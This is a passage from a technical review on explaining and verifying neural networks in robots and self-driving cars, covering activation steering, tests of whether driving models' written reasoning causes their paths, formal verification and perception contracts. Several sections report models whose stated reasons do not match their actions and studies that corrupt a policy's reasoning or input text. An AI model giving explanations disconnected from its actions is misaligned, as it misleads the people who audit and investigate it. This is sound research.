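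Injection into an earlier layer can reveal more, because the later layers still process the new image. In another experiment, the team replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a single direction to the activations at layer 2 of π0.5's vision-language part. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 when it received only the filler and 6 when the team added a random direction instead. The later layers had to compute the movement from the scene, so the direction probably represents a goal rather than a complete path.

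However, the team had calculated the direction from runs in the same scene, so the goal could still be a place rather than an object. A more direct test would be to move the object, then add the direction calculated from the old layout and see whether the arm goes to the object or to where it used to be.

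## Does a robot's stated reasoning match its decision?

Some robots describe their actions in words, such as "slow down to yield to the pedestrian". An engineer can read these descriptions directly, without the interpretation that an autoencoder's features need. But each description is also an output of the network, and it can mention something that had no effect on the robot's movement.

### Where the words come from

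The simplest design trains a model to comment on driving. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator* reports that LINGO-1, from 2023, learned from expert drivers who commented as they drove. It didn't control the car, so its commentary could not have affected the driving. Its successor, LINGO-2, does drive, and *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2* (Wood, 2024) describes it as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, its language model receives the camera images as tokens, together with the car's speed and route, and produces both a path and a commentary. The path and commentary will probably often agree because they come from the same network, but they may still depend on different parts of the image.

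Other models answer questions about the scene. DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers about recorded street scenes, links questions about what is there, what it will do next and how the car should respond. The driving model ORION answers several rounds of such questions, but its planner receives a list of numbers from the language model instead of the written answers. In *SimLingo*, a later model from Wayve, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that question answering is useful for driving only if it is aligned with the car's actions.

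*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a driving model that writes its reasons before it plans a path. Each decision takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write about 40 tokens of reasoning. An action expert like the one in π0 then produces a path for the next six seconds. It receives the stored activations for the images, the car's recent motion and the text, so the path can depend on the text but doesn't have to.

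The model learned to write reasons from 700,000 video segments of human driving. People labelled roughly a tenth of them, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest. The labeller looked for possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, checked what the car did in the six seconds after it, and wrote a sentence connecting the two. Each sentence is an observer's account of another driver's decision, so a model that imitates these sentences well has learned to write plausible reasons. NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo-1.5, in 2026.

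### Testing "yielding to the pedestrian"

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at 8 metres per second. Its driving model outputs the explanation "slow down to yield to the pedestrian" and a plan to brake at 1 metre per second squared, which takes the car 24 metres in the next four seconds instead of 32. An engineer erases the pedestrian from every camera image and runs the model again with the same random noise. The new path also covers 24 metres, so the planned braking didn't depend on the pedestrian.

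The new text helps locate the problem. If it reads "slow down for the speed bump", the bump may have been the real cause. If it reads "keep speed, the road is clear", the text changed with the picture but the path doesn't follow the text. If it still mentions the pedestrian, the text isn't describing the picture.

An unchanged path doesn't quite prove that the first reason was false, because a red light beyond the crossing would make the car brake with or without the pedestrian. Similarly, either brake light was enough in the earlier occlusion example. The engineer has to erase both the pedestrian and the red light, or choose a scene with only one reason to slow down.

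Erasing the pedestrian also tests the pedestrian's effect rather than the sentence's. To test the sentence, the engineer leaves the pedestrian in the picture, replaces the text with "proceed at the current speed" and lets the model plan from there. If the path still covers 24 metres, the meaning of the words made no difference. She can also delete the text to see whether the path depends on there being any text at all.

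### Changing the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran tests of this kind on four driving models. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset. A model may react to any change in wording, so for each scene they calculated

effect = path change after the edit − path change after a paraphrase,

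where path change is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. To get a sense of scale, they also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average results in metres.

| Model and scenes | Delete the text | Replace it with dots | Rewrite the decision | Blank the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
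| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Deleting the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting the decision, for example from a nudge to the left to a nudge to the right, affected ORION no more than paraphrasing it did. For Alpamayo-1.5, deleting the text changed almost nothing, but rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average. A deletion test alone would therefore have suggested that AutoVLA's reasoning matters and Alpamayo-1.5's doesn't.

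Even for Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect was only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Some scenes may show no effect. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave the same model contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path did not change.

If the stated reasoning has only a weak effect on the decision, it is a poor explanation, but the weak effect may be good for safety. One of the edits replaced an instruction to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path ahead was clear. A model that compares the text with the camera images should ignore that statement, while one that follows the text is more dangerous when the text is wrong. For this reason, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) treats the reasoning of a robot arm's policy as a possible target for attackers. In its simulated tests, corrupted reasoning did the most harm on LIBERO-Goal,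 a set of ten tabletop tasks that share one scene and differ only in their goal.

Other text in the input can affect a model's decision more than its stated reasoning does. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) falsified the written information that driving models receive along with images. GPT-4o still described the scene correctly, saying for example that the car was in a lane and moving straight, but it planned a path based on the false information.

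### Changing the scene

Manalu and colleagues also used an editing tool to erase the object that each model had named as the reason for its decision, along with the object's shadows and reflections. After they discarded edits that left visible traces, they had 157 erased objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new reasoning never treated the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images.

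The path didn't always change when the stated reasoning did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. After the edit, its stated plan was to nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path was about the same. A change in the stated reasoning when a pedestrian is removed is therefore weak evidence that the path depends on the pedestrian.

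### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each unedited path went in the direction given in the text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of the 202 DriveLM scenes where the text specified left or right. Alpamayo-1.5's did in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. Some of these mismatches may not be real, because the team judged direction by where the path ended. For example, a car that moves left around a truck on a road bending right can still end up to the right of its original heading.

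AutoVLA's text therefore agrees with its path but has little influence on it. The model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left without either causing the other. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on its path but agrees with it less often. Text can match the action (consistency) without influencing it, so only an intervention can establish that changing the text would change the action (causal dependence).

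Training can reward a model when its planned driving matches its stated reasoning. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's software converts the planned path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour stated in the text. The model scores 1 for consistency if both speed and direction match and 0 otherwise. In an experiment with a small version of the model, this score averaged 0.62 before the reward-based training. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another AI model, the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but consistency fell to 0.53, so well-argued reasoning is not evidence that the driving matches it. Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85.

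A model can earn the consistency reward by making the path follow the text or by learning to describe the path it was going to take anyway. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) uses similar rule-based rewards, which leave the same ambiguity.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make this argument formally. If the text fully determines the action, the two must be consistent, but they can also be consistent when the model computes the action without using the text. They trained a critic to check five links, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the path fits the justification. A driving model rewarded using this critic produced fully consistent outputs 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% when the reward was for path accuracy alone. The average path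 error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. The critic was trained on Gemini's judgements and Gemini also scored the results, which may make the method look better than it is.

They then used Gemini to paint hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. The new model's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of them and its reasoning did so in 18.2%, so it must sometimes have reacted to a hazard without mentioning it. It both reacted and correctly gave the hazard as the reason in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes versus three.

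Robot arms have the same problem. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an arm that correctly planned to pick up the soup but then grasped the cream cheese. The paper's method generates several possible movements, simulates each one, and has a vision-language model choose the movement whose outcome best matches the written plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks. It also makes the action depend on the written plan, so if the plan is wrong, the method will select a movement that follows it anyway.

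### Removing the reasoning

Many papers justify their reasoning text by showing that models trained with it perform better. In difficult scenes, the best of Alpamayo-R1's six paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained only on paths. In 75 simulated closed-loop scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for the path-only model.

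This comparison shows that training on reasons helped, but it does not show that the car uses the sentence it writes at a given moment. The benefit may come from training alone, as with UniAD's auxiliary outputs. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps robot arms when it shapes the model's internal representations, and that making the reasoning longer or more explicit is not enough.

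Reasoning can also make a robot slower and less successful. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that when a version of π0 had to generate reasoning and actions in one stream of tokens, success on simulated tasks fell from 85.5% to 81.3% and each decision took four times as long. Generating the actions in parallel instead raised success to 96.8%. Reasoning seems to help most on long tasks. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), removing one part of the reasoning reduced a real two-armed robot's success from 85% to 70% overall, and from 90% to 60% on a task that required assembling an equation. It made no difference when the robot only had to hang up a cup. Each per-task figure comes from 20 trials.

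### Passengers, engineers and investigators

A passenger mainly wants to know what the car is about to do, and for that the text only has to match the car's actions. If the text reads "turning left" and the car turns left, it is useful whether or not the words caused the turn. But *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman et al., 2024), a simulated driving study with 232 people, found that errors in a car's explanations lowered people's ratings of its driving ability even when the driving was identical. The study concerned errors people could notice. A plausible wrong reason is harder to spot and may increase their trust instead.

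Engineers can use the text to decide where to look for faults. When Wu and colleagues' robot arm planned to fetch the soup but took the cream cheese, the plan suggested that the model had understood the task and that the fault lay in the movement. People can also correct the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* describes an earlier policy that did better on its hardest tasks after people's feedback was used to rewrite its reasoning, but notes that this works only if the actions depend on the text.

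The risk is greatest after an accident. In one of Foutter and colleagues' edited scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text stating that it would yield to a cyclist, but it steered without slowing down. If a real car did this and hit the cyclist, an investigator reading the log might conclude that the car had detected the danger and its brakes had failed. The manufacturer could then replace the brakes on every car and leave the fault in the planner. If the log also contains the camera images, the car's recent motion and the random noise the model used, the investigator can rerun the model with the cyclist erased or the stated reasoning rewritten, and see which change alters the path.

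## What can be proved about a perception network?

Erasing a cyclist from one picture shows how a driving model responds in that scene. Formal verification proves a property for every input in a stated set, including images that no camera has recorded.

Every such proof shows that the network meets its specification, meaning that no input satisfying a condition P makes it produce an output in a set Q of forbidden outputs. If such an input exists, the software can return it as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. The software may also run out of time before determining whether one exists. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, call a method complete if, given enough computing power, it will find any counterexample that exists. Faster methods are often incomplete. Their proofs are still valid, but when they fail to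 find a proof, the network may still meet the specification.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose the last part of a steering network receives two activations, n1 and n2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(n1 − n2) − ReLU(n2 − n1).

The car steers right when y is positive and left when y is negative. Suppose the road bends right whenever n1 − 0.5·n2 ≥ 0.5. An engineer wants to prove that the car never steers clearly left (y ≤ −0.4) in a right bend.

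The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. In a right bend n1 is at least 0.5, so n2 − n1 is at most 0.5, and the second ReLU is too. The first ReLU is never below 0, so the steering is at least −0.5, which doesn't rule out −0.4. The bound is too loose because it allows n1 = 0.5 together with n2 = 1, which doesn't count as a right bend.

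Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Here n2 − n1 lies between −1 and 0.5, and over that range the second ReLU never rises above the straight line (n2 − n1 + 1)/3. Therefore

y ≥ (n1 − n2 − 1)/3.

In a right bend, n1 is at least 0.5 + 0.5·n2, which is at least n2 when n2 is at most 1. So n1 − n2 is at least 0 and y is at least −1/3, which proves that y cannot be −0.4.

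An exact method splits the problem according to which ReLUs are active. If n1 ≥ n2, then y = n1 − n2, which is at least 0. If n1 < n2, the road can't be bending right. The lowest possible steering value in a right bend is therefore exactly 0, at n1 = n2 = 1. The car never steers left in a right bend, but it may go straight on, so nobody can prove that it always steers right.

### Why the problem is hard

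Every ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases. Julian and colleagues' small taxiing network has 32 of them, so there are up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. Exact methods try to avoid checking these one by one.

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input s lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints

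z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ U·a, z ≤ s − L(1 − a)

force the output z to equal s when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. SMT solvers (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) combine logic with arithmetic. They choose a state for some of the ReLUs, check whether the remaining equations have a solution, and learn from each contradiction which combinations to avoid.

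Other tools push a whole set of images through the network, layer by layer. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one pixel has the value 4 + α, with α between −2 and 2, and its neighbour has the value 3. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small region, which here is 4 + α when α is above −1 and 3 when α is below −1. An exact analysis therefore has to split the set in two. Splitting sets across many regions and layers can produce an exponential number of them. A faster alternative keeps a single set and introduces a new variable that is at least as large as both candidates and at most 6, but the set then includes outputs that the network can't produce.

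No known verification method is fast in every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with one layer and simple specifications. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known. An earlier proof did not limit the size of the numbers that a counterexample might need, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplies that limit.

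The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes 100 networks that do this. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and the puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A unit can test this clause by computing ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and further units rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. Finding an input that gives the right output is therefore the same as solving the puzzle.

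NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. Four tools solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

The most successful tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. They calculate bounds quickly on a graphics processor, and split a ReLU or an input range only when the bounds are too loose to settle the question. The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. The time limits ranged from 100 seconds per question to an average of 20 minutes for VGG16, an image classifier.

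| Test problem | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (no images) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, small camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
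| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the tool settled every question about it. Some of the VGG16 questions allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer questions allow every pixel to change. The people who proposed the transformer problem had also removed the easy cases. For traffic signs, no tool proved any property, and most of the properties were false because the networks misread a sign after changes of at most 1 to 15 brightness levels per pixel.

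OpenVLA has about fifty times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition, so current robot-arm policies are much larger than the networks these results cover. PilotNet, with 250,000 weights, is well within the competition's size range. For a network like that, stating a useful condition P may be harder than doing the calculation.

A verifier is software and can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, an SMT-style tool, and one for α,β-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. Those proofs may be right, but ACT had 10 faulty results on other problems, and a false claim here would probably have gone unnoticed because the proposers had removed the cases with known counterexamples. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its results, so an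 output proved to be just within the limit may fall outside it. The organisers would like tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

### Why small pixel changes don't add up to a bend

Many of the image questions in the competition concern local robustness. In these questions, P contains one recorded image and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount at each pixel, and Q contains the wrong answers. A proof of this kind covers an enormous number of images, but they all look much the same to a person, and they don't include a photograph of the same bend taken from two metres further along the road.

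Allowing larger pixel changes doesn't solve this. Kouvaros and Lomuscio measured how far two altered copies of a handwritten digit were from the original image. A brightened copy, still easy to read, was 17.16 away, while a copy with random noise, much harder to classify, was only 16.02 away. Any limit loose enough to include the bright copy therefore also includes the noisy one, and the network would have to give the same answer for both.

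One proposed method adds a formula for the change in the image to the network as an extra layer. For a change in lighting, the formula turns each pixel value p into μp + ν, where μ controls contrast and ν controls brightness. The verifier then searches over μ and ν instead of over every pixel. Similar layers can shift or enlarge the picture. The result still applies to only one starting image, so a proof for a picture of a straight road does not cover a picture of a bend.

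The indoor-object problem in the table also concerns a physical change, in this case camera movement. Its proofs cover movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The car in *DeepDriving* travelled about two metres between commands, roughly 200,000 times as far.

As with pedestrians, nobody has a practical way to define "the road bends right" in terms of pixels. Cheng and colleagues found that if P instead allows every possible image, the verifier always returns counterexamples, such as images without texture. Experts reject these because no camera on a road would produce them.

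### Audi's waypoint network

Cheng and colleagues therefore stated the condition in terms of the network's late layers. A person labels training images by whether the road bends right, and a small classifier learns to predict the labels from the activations in one late layer. In the worked example, this classifier is the rule n1 − 0.5·n2 ≥ 0.5.

The verifier can then ignore everything before that layer. Every image produces some set of activations there, so if no set of activations both satisfies the classifier and leads to a forbidden output, no image can either. The proof involves only the last few layers, even if the whole network has millions of units.

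The team restricted the proof to an envelope, the range of activations that the training images produced, because covering every possible set of activations would be too cautious. The images came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany and covered different lanes and weather. If a unit's activation ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 on the training images, the proof covers only values in that range. Separate ranges for each unit were often too loose, so in some cases the team also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring units. For example, two activations might each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. Separate ranges would still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1.

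The last part is a runtime monitor, which checks whether the activations for each new image fall inside the envelope and raises a warning if they don't. The proof is conditional because it doesn't cover images that trigger the warning.

The late layers of Audi's network contained only ReLUs and a linear rescaling step, so the team could turn the question into a mixed-integer program. Under these conditions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but they could not prove the same for steering straight on.

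The small network in the worked example has the same pattern, since y = −0.4 is impossible but y = 0 is possible. The counterexample with y = 0 has activations n1 = n2 = 1, which may not be produced by any photograph. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their attempt failed because of a real limitation in Audi's network. They may be right, but an envelope built from ranges and differences can also contain combinations of activations that no road would produce.

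The successful proof also depends on the envelope. Suppose a few unusual training images extend the ranges of n1 and n2 to [0, 2]. Then n1 = 1.5 and n2 = 2 still count as a right bend, because 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, but the steering is −0.5, which is forbidden. The proof fails as soon as the upper limit reaches 1.8. Collecting more varied images therefore reduces warnings on the road, but it can also reduce what engineers can prove.

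The proof also relies on the classifier to recognise right bends. Cheng and colleagues first assume it is perfect, then allow for errors. Mistaking a straight road for a bend does no harm, because the proof then covers more images than it needs to, but the proof doesn't cover an image if the classifier misses a real bend. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on any bends the classifier missed in training.

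This figure can sound better than it is. If a fifth of all images show right bends and the classifier misses 5% of those, γ is 1%, so the guarantee holds for 99% of images but doesn't cover one right bend in 20. The monitor may not catch these misses, because a bend that the classifier fails to recognise can produce activations well inside the envelope. Engineers also have to estimate γ from test images, which makes the argument partly statistical.

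For some conditions, the method fails at the first step. A classifier that the team trained to detect traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The team suggests that a network trained to output a waypoint discards information that the waypoint doesn't depend on, so little of it is left in the late layers. If so, the team can't state the requirement "never move left when there is a car on the left" in this form. If the network's late layers contain no information about neighbouring cars, the waypoint it suggests can't depend on those cars, and some other part of the vehicle has to prevent a collision.

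### Proofs through an image generator

Another approach defines the set of images with a second network instead of a condition on pixels. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained such a network to generate runway images for TaxiNet.

The generator was trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of runway. It takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. During training, a second network was trained to distinguish the generated images from the simulator's, and the generator was trained to produce images that the second network would mistake for the simulator's.

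Katz and colleagues then connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input, making a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. This makes P easy to state, for example as "between 1.0 and 1.2 metres off the line, with a heading error between 2 and 2.5 degrees, for any values of the latent variables".

They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, the verifier found the lowest and highest possible steering commands to within 0.0001. They then combined these limits with equations for the aircraft's motion and, assuming one steering command per second, proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway if it started anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error.

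Katz and colleagues could do the calculation only because they kept the tiny grey images used by Julian and colleagues and replaced the original image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes this replacement.

The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also tried training a small generator directly against the discriminator, the network trained to spot generated images. This version appeared to produce only views from between the centreline dashes. A proof that used it would have left out the views that show a dash, without revealing the gap. They therefore used the small generator trained to imitate the larger one.

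To measure coverage, the researchers used verification software to find the closest image the generator could make to each training image. On their scale, changing one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1. Of the two versions of the generator, the one they chose came closer to the training images. Its worst match had the edge line at a slightly wrong angle. Because the matches are rarely exact, the proof strictly speaking covers images similar to the training images rather than the training images themselves.

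This measure also can't detect what the training images lack. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. If those 200 metres of runway had no puddles, the generator could score well without producing one, and the proof would not apply to a wet runway. Cheng and colleagues' monitor might flag an image that differs from the training data in this way, but the generator method has no such check.

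A generator can also have the opposite problem and produce images that no camera would. Katz and colleagues' first results showed strange artefacts when the latent variables were close to −1 or 1, so they limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which hardly affected the coverage score.

The calculations have become easier. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) approximated the combined taxiing network with linear formulas and found that checking their error was difficult for the best verifiers. The 2026 competition included 60 of these checks, and eight verifiers settled all of them.

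Another problem in the competition is closer to the gap estimate in *DeepDriving*. A generator draws a scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier must check whether the estimate always stays within a range slightly wider than the range of chosen distances. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. The second network is the discriminator trained with the generator, so the results are weak evidence about how a separately trained perception network would do, even on the same generated pictures.

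## Can the whole robot be proved safe when perception makes errors?

A robot can stay safe even if its perception is often wrong, as long as the errors are small enough for the controller to handle. Engineers can calculate how large the errors can be from the controller and the robot's motion, without analysing the perception network. They can then prove that the whole robot is safe whenever perception errors stay within that limit. The proof assumes that the errors stay within the limit, and only tests can supply evidence that they will.

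### How much error a controller can absorb

Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre. Let x be its offset to the right in metres and z the camera's estimate of x. At each step the controller steers against the estimate, while wind and bumps push the car by an amount w:

x′ = x − k·z + w,

where x′ is the next offset. Let k be 0.5, let w be at most 0.2 metres in either direction, and let the camera's error be at most E. In the worst case,

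|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5E + 0.2.

If the car starts within its limit, |x| is at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most 0.7 + 0.5E. This is no more than 1 if E is at most 0.6 metres. The car is then still within its limit after one step, and therefore after every later step. For example, when the car is 1 metre off centre, the camera may report only 0.4. The controller steers back by 0.2 metres and a gust pushes the car out by 0.2, which puts it exactly on the limit. The proof covers errors in any order, including a camera that reads too low every time.

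A single value of E is stricter than necessary. The next offset stays within the limit whenever z lies between 2x − 1.6 and 2x + 1.6. At the lane's centre, the camera may be wrong by up to 1.6 metres in either direction. At 1 metre to the right, it may overestimate the offset by up to 2.6 metres but underestimate it by only 0.6, because an underestimate leaves the car too close to the edge. An average error, such as the 0.16 metres in *DeepDriving*, doesn't distinguish between these cases.

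Researchers call such a set of permitted outputs a perception contract. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) writes it as M(x, e), where x is the robot's true state and e is the environment, such as the lighting and road surface. Every output in M must keep the robot safe (correctness), and the real network's output must always fall in M (conformance). Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary mathematics or software tools. Proving conformance is at least as hard as verifying the network, so researchers usually measure it instead.

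The same calculation works for an end-to-end policy that has no readable estimate. If u is the distance the policy steers the car back, the car stays within its limit whenever u is between x − 0.8 and x + 0.8. Engineers would measure how often the policy's commands fall in that range.

### Contracts for a car and a farm robot

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a simulated electric car driving at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the pixels that belong to lane markings, and other software converts them into the car's distance from the lane's centre and its angle to the lane. The contract limits only these two numbers, so it works the same way whether or not the software recognises lane markings first.

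The team divided the possible positions and angles into cells. Within each cell, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the network's usual output from the true values, which accounts for any consistent bias. An optimisation program then searched for the output closest to this prediction that would make the car unsafe, and the team drew M as a disc around the prediction that stops just short of that unsafe output. They then replaced the camera and network with M in the controller's C code, and the program checker CBMC confirmed that the car stayed safe for every output in M.

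To measure conformance, the team took at least 300 simulated images per cell and counted how many outputs fell inside M. They call this fraction the precision. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

true precision ≥ measured precision − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of images and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 300 images and δ at 0.1, the margin is 0.062. If 291 of the 300 outputs (97%) fall inside M, engineers can be 90% confident that the true figure is at least 90.8% for images drawn in the same way.

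With the finest division, into 160 cells, several cells scored over 90%. Scores also rose when the tests covered only two-lane roads instead of roads with two, four and six lanes. Surprisingly, scores were close to zero where the car was centred and pointing straight ahead, because Hsieh and colleagues had required that the car's deviation never increase. In the worked example without wind, this would require E to be no larger than |x|, so a car 1 centimetre off centre would need a camera accurate to 1 centimetre. When the team required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit, the low scores in the middle disappeared. The low scores remained where the car was well off centre and pointing further out, where it was in real danger.

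The farm robot drives under the leaves between rows of crops, and its network estimates the same two quantities. The robot hits the plants if it strays more than 38 centimetres from the middle of the row. The team tested it in simulated fields of corn at three stages of growth and tobacco at two. Scores were again low near the ideal path and higher for smaller cells.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe. An output outside M need not cause an accident, since the next estimate may correct it, but bad outputs may also come together. If 3% of the outputs on a ten-minute drive break the contract, they add up to 18 seconds. The controller could probably cope if those errors were scattered, but not if low sun made every estimate wrong for 18 seconds in a row. A test therefore has to show that the network stays inside M in the conditions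 the robot will meet, and has to cover runs of consecutive images as well as single ones.

A contract can also help define those conditions. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm that refines a contract using test data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. The algorithm finds positions and environmental conditions in which the vehicle can operate safely, and the analysis identified a low sun as potentially unsafe. An operator could exclude landings into a low sun from the operational design domain, or add another sensor for those landings.

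### Correcting an estimate while driving

A moving car can't look up M(x) because its true position x is unknown. It can instead work backwards from the camera's output to all the states that could have produced it. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses this inverse, and Miao, Darir and Mitra also use it in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026). Their software finds the set of possible states, picks the riskiest one, and gives the controller the estimate that would be correct for that state in place of the original one.

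In the lane example with E at 0.6, a reading of 0.4 metres means the car is somewhere between 0.2 metres left and 1 metre right of centre. The software assumes it is 1 metre right, so the controller steers back by 0.5 metres instead of 0.2. If the car was really 0.2 metres left, it is now 0.7 metres left, or 0.9 with a gust, which is still within the limit.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. The car used mediated perception, with the object detector YOLO for the vehicle and LaneNet for the lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With the true values from the simulator, the car completed all of them safely. With YOLO and LaneNet, it safely completed only nine, all in clear weather. In the other 45, it had a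 collision or left its lane.

The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios safe (73%) and increased the car's travel time by an average of 2.8%. In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had been outside the estimated set. Nine of these failures were with one controller, three with another and none with the third, which drove the same roads in the same weather. The harm from a broken contract therefore depends on the controller as well as the network.

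The estimated sets came from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary at random so that repeated runs give a spread of answers. The team trained it on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. When tested on driving outside the training data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The safety theorem requires 100%, so it doesn't apply to the system as built. Conformal prediction, which uses separate test data to set the size of such sets, can make the rate of misses more predictable but can't reduce it to zero.

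The theorem also assumes that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This is reasonable for following distance, because braking that is hard enough for a 15-metre gap is also hard enough for a 25-metre gap. The assumption can fail for steering. In the lane example, a reading of 0 means the car may be up to 0.6 metres off centre on either side. Suppose the software assumes the car is 0.6 metres to the right when it is 0.6 metres to the left. The controller steers 0.3 metres further left, a gust adds 0.2, and the car ends up 1.1 metres off centre. Without the correction, it would have stayed within 0.8 metres of centre. Tests of such a system must therefore check that the set contains the true state and that the response to the riskiest state is safe for all the others.

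### Replacing the camera with probabilities

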